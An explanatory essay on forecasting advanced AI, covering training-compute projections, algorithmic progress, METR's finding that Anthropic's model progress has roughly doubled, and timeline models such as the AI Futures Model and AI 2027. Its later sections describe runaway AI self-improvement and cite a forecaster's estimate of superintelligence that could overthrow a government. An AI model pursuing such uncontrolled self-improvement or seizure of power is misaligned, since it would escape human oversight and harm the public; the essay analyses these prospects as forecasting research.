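These forecasts have a good record, but a short one. They all extended a trend by at most a few years, during which companies were mostly finishing what they had already ordered. The record therefore doesn't show that the trend can continue to 2040.

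### Two projections to 2040

Both projections start from Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. In the first, training compute grows fivefold every year. In the second, it grows at that rate until mid-2028, when spending and the length of training runs level off, and then by 49% a year as chips improve.

| Mid-year | Fivefold growth throughout | Spending levels off in 2028 | Ratio |
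|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 11 |
| 2040 | 1.5 × 10³⁷ FLOP | 7.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 million |

The projections differ by a factor of 11 in 2030, which is not much more than a year and a half of growth at the recent pace, and by a factor of two million in 2040. If chips improve by only 30% a year after 2028, the lower figure for 2040 falls to 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a small change compared with the gap between the columns. The projection for 2040 therefore depends almost entirely on when spending stops growing.

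The first projection becomes less plausible over time because of what the training runs would cost. At about $2 an hour for an H100, Grok 4's training would cost $0.7 billion. With chips improving 49% a year, the 2030 run would cost about $300 billion and need 170 million H100e for nine months, more than three times all that chip makers have sold so far. That is extreme, though a company that expected to automate most office work might try it. The 2040 run would cost around $50 quadrillion, roughly 500 times the world's current annual output. Fivefold annual growth until 2040 would therefore require either an economy that AI had already transformed or chips that improve far faster than they ever have. In the second projection, each run from 2028 onwards costs about $26 billion, which several companies could afford.

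### When spending stops growing

Epoch AI expects the growth of compute to slow within a few years for a related reason. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, partly because the company has taken a larger share of the world's chips. Once the leading developers use most of those chips, growth at that pace would require the whole industry to more than double its spending each year. If spending is perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

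Progress could slow considerably if training compute grew only through better chips. If each tenfold increase in compute improves models by about the same amount, developers get one such improvement every 17 months at the current pace of growth. With better chips alone, they would wait nearly six years.

The reply is that a plateau in spending is not a plateau in compute. A company that spends the same amount every year still adds chips every year, and each year's purchase is more powerful than the last. Suppose sales of computing capacity grow 2.5-fold a year until spending goes flat. The stock at that moment is about 1.7 times the last year's sales. Sales in the next five years are then 1.5, 2.2, 3.3, 4.9 and 7.3 times that year's, which brings the stock to 21 times, about 13 times what it was when spending stopped rising. With chips improving 30% a year, the stock still grows eightfold.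 (Old chips wear out, but by then they are a small part of the total.)

Even the chips running at the end of 2025, equivalent to 16 million H100s, could do about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, as much as 400 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Researchers could use these chips for experiments, and better methods would get more out of each run. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

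Both sides can be right, because one is about how fast compute grows and the other is about how much there would be. A plateau would leave developers with far more compute than they have today, but each further tenfold increase would take years. Unless AI pays for its own expansion, hardware will contribute more to progress between now and about 2030 than in the decade after. If superhuman AI hasn't arrived by about 2030, its arrival will depend mainly on better methods.

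## Projecting algorithmic progress when AI does part of the research

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. It can come from better network design, better training text, or a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Forecasters combine methods and hardware into effective compute, which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gain in its methods since a base year. If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms.

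Algorithmic progress is harder to project than progress in chips. Companies keep their best methods secret, and AI now does part of the research that produces them, so the past pace of progress may be a poor guide to the future pace.

### Measuring better methods

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by fixing a score and estimating how much compute a developer would have needed to reach it in each year. For language models, the score is often the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and its date. They estimated that better methods took about eight months to lower the loss by as much as a doubling of compute would have. At that rate, the compute needed for a given loss falls 2.8-fold a year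 (2^(12/8)).

If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year (2.8 × 5). Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so methods account for about 39% of the growth (log 2.8 ÷ log 14) and hardware for the rest.

The eight-month figure covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later training that produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models were the main cause. The 2024 estimate therefore probably understates how fast methods have improved since then.

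Estimates of algorithmic progress may also attribute to better methods some gains that depended on more hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) breaks progress down into individual innovations and finds that some of the most important save far more compute in large models than in small ones. Its extrapolation suggests that two of these innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was Chinchilla scaling, which meant training smaller models on more text than developers had used before.

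Suppose a new training method multiplies efficiency by 1 at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is no gain, and that this multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, reaching 8 at 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. A developer whose runs grew that fast would become about 53% more efficient each year from this method alone, while a university group that stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP would gain nothing.

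Small developers should therefore expect less from published methods than the average rate suggests, and a compute cap might erode more slowly than an eight-month halving time implies. If larger runs produced much of the past improvement in methods, a leveling-off in chip spending around 2028 would slow progress in methods as well as hardware. Many forecasters would instead assume that methods keep improving at their old pace and sustain overall progress. The evidence for this dependence on larger runs ends in 2023 and rests partly on extrapolation, so it justifies wider error bars more than a particular lower estimate.

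### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders can apply these measures only to published models, and the leading developers no longer disclose the compute behind theirs. METR had more access when it investigated Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

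On 5 November, METR published its assessment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup factor of 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the assessment.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test is a poor yardstick over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch index avoids this by placing models and tests on a common scale. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the test is

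1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

On Epoch AI's scale, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on that test. A program estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they have scores on different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. GPT-5 was rated 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro was rated about 162 in April 2026.

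"Twice as fast" here means twice as many points a year. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to what can be concluded from the index alone.

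The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit quite well if scores jumped once when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR rejects the explanation that there was only a jump, with no faster growth afterward, because the newest unreleased models continue the steeper trend.

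### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

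The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI doing research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models also began to improve roughly twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. This would also help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration makes the old trend steeper.

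This explanation fits the timing well and is compatible with METR's view of late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgment about October 2026, but METR's reasons for that judgment are redacted. More data should help, because a delayed benefit from reasoning training would leave scores rising steadily at the new rate, whereas AI that increasingly speeds up research would probably make them rise faster still.

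Lifland and colleagues translate METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Attributing 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives the same number. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and they moved their forecast dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3.

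Outsiders can't check the central judgment because Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, but the estimates of algorithmic progress are also the most direct evidence on the question. The removed material is unlikely to be conclusive, since METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

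Earlier disclosures give some reason to think that the public learns late how much AI is speeding up research. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

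METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers see early signs of such contributions.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates a factor of about ten. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her estimate depends on three assumptions.

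She assumes first that compute and software multiply:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency.

AI that helps with research improves software but leaves the number of chips unchanged, so all the acceleration has to come from software. If software normally accounts for a share s of the growth in effective compute, doubling the total growth requires software to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if the share is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Both figures fall within the range of 2 to 3 that Cotra uses because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. With the 39% share implied by the 2024 estimate, software would have to improve about 3.6 times as fast.

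Next, she assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally. Economists call this kind of formula a Cobb-Douglas function:

rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips, which kept progress steady. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but hiring continues at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more each month to maintain the new speed. After several months, she thinks, the factor might have risen from between four and nine to around ten, though she considers that figure very uncertain.

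Cotra uses a factor of ten to mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking, so that they experience ten days for each calendar day. Ten times as many researchers would get less done than this, because people in large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating.

This result depends heavily on weighting labour and experiment compute equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and experiment compute 0.3, making software progress two to three times as fast would take only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. With the weights reversed, it would take 10 to 39 times as much. The argument also assumes that a one-point gain on AECI represents the same proportional gain in effective compute before and after October 2025. If newer methods raise test scores more than general ability, the true acceleration is smaller, and so is the researchers' speed-up.

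Cotra points out that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and the match could easily be a coincidence. People judge their own speed badly. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Working faster is also not the same as producing more value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

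An older estimate of the same quantity comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which considers how large a staff speed-up a company would value as much as its AI. In April 2026 Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth as much as a 4x speed-up, with staff doing four hours of work in every hour without AI. Models have improved since then, but a rise from below four to ten in half a year would be very fast. Some of the gap probably comes from error in one or the other estimate.

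### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Better AI speeds up AI research, which leads to further improvements in AI. This feedback loop accelerates only if each improvement raises research output by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. Let each doubling of software efficiency multiply research output by a, and let each new doubling require b times as much research as the one before. Then each doubling takes b/a times as long as the previous one. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If a is 1.6 and b is 1.3, the tenth takes less than one month. If a is 1.3 and b is 1.6, the tenth takes more than three years. If a and b are equal, every doubling takes six months.

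Nobody knows either number well, but the square-root formula gives a rough idea of a. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If experiments still need the same amount of compute, research output rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. If better methods also halve the compute needed for every useful experiment, output doubles. So a lies between 1.4 and 2 if the formula holds and twice as many copies do twice the work.

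We can roughly estimate b from past progress. As long as progress was steady, research output must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Suppose a company's experiment compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total compute has, and its research staff doubled. By the same formula, research output grew √8 ≈ 2.8-fold a year. If software efficiency doubled every eight months, there were 1.5 doublings a year, and b was 2.8^(1/1.5), or about 2. If newer training methods mean that efficiency doubled every four months instead, b was only about 1.4.

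The two ranges are the same, so we can't determine from these figures whether progress would run away or fade, but they do show which measurements would matter. If larger runs produced much of the measured progress, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, researchers' effort produced less than it seemed and b is higher. If small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models, experiments need less compute as methods improve and a is higher.

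If the feedback loop of AI improving AI research fades, progress will still continue because developers keep adding chips. A runaway loop couldn't last forever, since any task requires some computation. But after a few years, the two cases would produce very different models.

### Experiments as the bottleneck

The main argument against runaway algorithmic progress is that ideas need testing. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that AI lets engineers write and debug experiments in hours instead of days, but that each test still needs cluster time, electricity and clean data. Researchers who produce experiments faster then wait longer to run them.

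If an experiment takes two days to code and two days to run, coding 12 times as fast cuts the total from four days to about 2.2. That is 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Researchers can run several experiments at once, but only if they have enough chips. So Anthropic's staff could be right that they work 12 times as fast, even if the company's models improve only twice as fast.

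This is more pessimistic than Cotra's formula, in which enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. With a hundred times the labour and the same chips, her formula gives ten times the progress. If researchers can't do without large experiments, adding labour stops helping much earlier.

The METR assessment is evidence that Anthropic hasn't hit such a limit yet. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, although the company could have moved chips from other work to experiments. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

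The argument for runaway progress starts from the claim that AI research suits AI's strengths. Patel (2026) observes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI has solved famous mathematical problems without showing that it can ask deep new questions. That is a serious shortcoming in mathematics, where the aim is to understand, but it matters less to an AI company, which mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model and can test this. Patel expects persistent models with knowledge of every neighbouring field to find many improvements that people have overlooked. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

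Patel's example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because other researchers had already found the main ideas. But the transformer is one of the two innovations whose advantage grows with scale, so someone who combined these ideas in 2015 and tested them on a small model might not have noticed how valuable they were. AI can shorten the search for such combinations, but finding out which ones matter may still take a large training run.

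AI could also ease the shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this on eight open-ended research tasks. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. Each attempt ends after 40 H100-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the experiment compute has a multiplier of two.

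Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, but the 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be small. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If the same multiplier applied at an AI company, it would have the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. In Cotra's formula, that alone would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast. Researchers' labour would then have sped up by less than she estimates, because better experiments would explain part of the acceleration.

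However, the rapid trend appears only in how soon models match the experts. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of the final results, they found no acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Perhaps scores flatten towards the end of an attempt, so that a slightly better model reaches the expert's score much sooner. A company that wants to save compute would care about how soon models match the experts, while one that wants results nobody has achieved before would care more about the quality of the final results.

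Models look weaker at judging ideas that nobody has tested yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among the researchers themselves. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write over 90,000 research proposals from literature that stopped in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model whose ideas were better than the researchers' would also score lower, a problem TasteVal avoids by scoring results.

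TasteVal's weakness is its small scale. At 40% of peak speed, 40 hours on an H100 comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one nine-millionth of the compute that trained Grok 4. A model that chooses well among experiments of that size can save a company many small runs. Predicting which results will hold up in a run millions of times larger is a separate skill, and would ease the bottleneck most.

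## Turning the trends into dates

Forecasters can turn growth in compute and better methods into a date for superhuman AI only if they also guess how much of both it will take. They have based that guess on the human brain, on the length of the tasks models can do, and on how much AI speeds up researchers. The most elaborate forecasts combine such guesses in a simulation.

### Starting from the brain

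The oldest method is to estimate how much computation the brain does and predict when machines will match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each arrived at the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which recounts this history, rates the method's record as surprisingly good.

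In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train an AI comparable to the human brain, not just to run one, and treated better methods as equivalent to more compute. One of her reference points was the learning a person does while growing up. If the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common guess, its first thirty years come to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Another was the total computation evolution did to produce the brain, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Weighing these and other reference points, she reached a median estimate of 2050 for the arrival of AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

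The weak assumption is that we can estimate what an artificial system needs from the brain. Grok 4's training took about 500 times the thirty-year figure, and Grok 4 is not superhuman. The evolutionary figure might be far too high, and a range of seventeen factors of ten allows almost any date. Tom Davidson later built a model that used Cotra's compute requirement and accounted for AI's help with research. It first gave 2040, and with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

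### Extrapolating time horizons

Since 2025, most forecasters have preferred to extrapolate what models can do. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

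chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.86, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as h. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

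The best models' horizon is now about one working week, or 40 hours. It has recently doubled every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. To predict when AI could replace a company's programmers, a forecaster also needs to know the threshold, or how long a horizon that would require. Nobody knows. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. The AI Futures Project reports that he cut his estimate of the threshold from three years to one this spring because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

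The number of doublings needed is log₂(threshold ÷ 40 hours). The dates below assume a working year of 2,000 hours and a start in November 2026.

| Threshold, in working time | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| 1 year | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 3 years | 7.2 | January 2029 | February 2031 |
| 100 years | 12.3 | July 2030 | January 2034 |

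Kokotajlo's change of threshold makes the date six months earlier at the faster pace and eleven months earlier at the slower. His thresholds are also for 80% success, while the table's starting horizon is presumably for 50%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, every date is 2.3 doublings later, which is 8 months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower.

Even the hundred-year threshold gives a date no later than the mid-2030s. Someone who expects a much later date must think that the trend will slow, or that no horizon on tasks like these would be enough. There are good reasons for the second view. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and the people it times have as little background knowledge as a new hire.

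The faster pace may not last. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 110 days (3.6 months) now. In December 2025, Kokotajlo favored the explanation that companies had started to use far more reinforcement learning, which they can't keep increasing at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute. *METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. That hasn't happened so far, and people who allowed for a slower pace have had to revise their forecasts. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of this year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, she called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities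 (again)* (2026).

### A trend that is harder to see

METR is finding it difficult to continue the chart because its older tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The new set has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of the human times in it are estimates. Paying experts to spend months on a task just to time them would be very expensive.

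Errors in the horizon itself have a fairly small effect on the dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler reworked METR's older data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. If the true horizon today is 17 hours or 92 hours instead of 40, the dates in the table shift by about four months at the faster pace. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time as well. The published data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

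Judgment is the bigger gap, and METR has too few tasks that test it to extrapolate a trend. On one of them, designing a new test of AI, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year ago it rated every model "clearly below the bar". That is clear progress, but we can't tell from it whether a model will match the best researchers in one year or in ten.

### Extrapolating researchers' speed-up

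How much faster AI makes programmers is closer to what forecasters want to know. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published a simple version in August. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, they assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a u of 20. Then u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

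5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

and gives May 2028. The threshold is less of a guess than a time horizon, because "twenty times as fast" has a meaning of its own.

This method avoids relying on an uncertain threshold, but its weak point is the starting value, which is also uncertain. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. The same formula gives May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and September 2027 with a starting value of 4.

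### The AI Futures Model

The first of three stages in the AI Futures Project's simulation ends with an Automated Coder. The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon to a threshold, then adjusted for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The project favours this last adjustment because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's date was five years later without it. Since August, the model has been able to use how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue, instead of the time horizon, and all three measures gave similar dates.

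In the second stage, AI learns a skill called research taste, which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage is short if automated coding greatly speeds up research, or if AI already has good judgment when it starts. It is long if the company has to wait for experiments to finish. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher.

The third stage is takeoff, in which AI does all the AI research. Its speed depends on whether AI's judgment improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the median settings in December 2025, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if judgment were the only thing improving. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter instead. Some runs went from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months, while others stalled until the company had more chips.

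Running the model many times with different settings produces a spread of dates. Some settings are based on data, and the rest are guesses. The weakest step in dating superhuman AI is the last, where the model converts skill at AI research into skill at everything else. The AI Futures Project describes this conversion as very rough.

### Nineteen months of revisions

When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the Automated Coder, was 2030. His model gave December 2028, but he distrusted it.

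The December 2025 version of the model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old version had, mostly because it corrected mistakes. The old version did not account for software progress getting harder or for the compute that experiments need, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would help. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of an Automated Coder was then late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032.

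New evidence brought the dates forward again. By spring the two medians were mid-2028 and mid-2030, and in August they were November 2027 and January 2030. In the August forecasts, Lifland also gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, and their colleague Brendan Halstead gave the same chance that it would arrive after January 2050.

Then METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. On 10 November, all the forecasters in the group said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues gave several estimates to support them.

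| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | some time in 2027 |
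| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The estimates share evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several rely on METR's heavily redacted assessment or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves.

Another problem with the February 2027 estimate is that it relies on the August model's most extreme runs. It keeps only the runs that match the acceleration, which had less than a 4% chance at best under that model. This is reasonable if the model was sound and reality happened to follow an unlikely path. But such a surprising result also suggests that the model is wrong, in which case its extreme runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

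Other forecasters also moved their dates in November, though most moved them less. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that there is a one in three chance of having superintelligence within a year that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, put the chance before 2029 above 50%.

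### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions about 2025 for its authors to grade them. For each one, they compared actual progress with predicted progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

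Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace that the authors' model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which they had drawn incorrectly.

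In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought in February that slower growth in compute and staff would push the 65% case back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This is a good record for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. Todd similarly found that what the leaders of AI companies said would happen in six months mostly took six to eighteen. But the authors graded their own predictions, and those for 2025 were easier because they mostly extended existing trends, while those for 2027 depend on AI doing the research.

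### The case against short timelines

The best evidence against the short timelines comes from figures that OpenAI and Google published on the work their own employees give to AI, which Naam (2026) uses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the time horizon on this work (the length of task AI can complete) is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. For the same models, extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and those from *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long.

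A fixed gap between test scores and real work would only delay the forecasts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the faster pace and about three years at the slower. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is growing, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. If AI performance on real work improves much more slowly than test scores, the dates in the table above could be too early by decades.

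Naam's critics reply that some of the tasks employees hand over are impossible. If a quarter of them were, no system could complete 80% of them. Impossible tasks could explain a short horizon, but they would explain a widening gap only if employees were handing over more of them than before. The critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

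Epoch AI found the same weakness on a small scale when it gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

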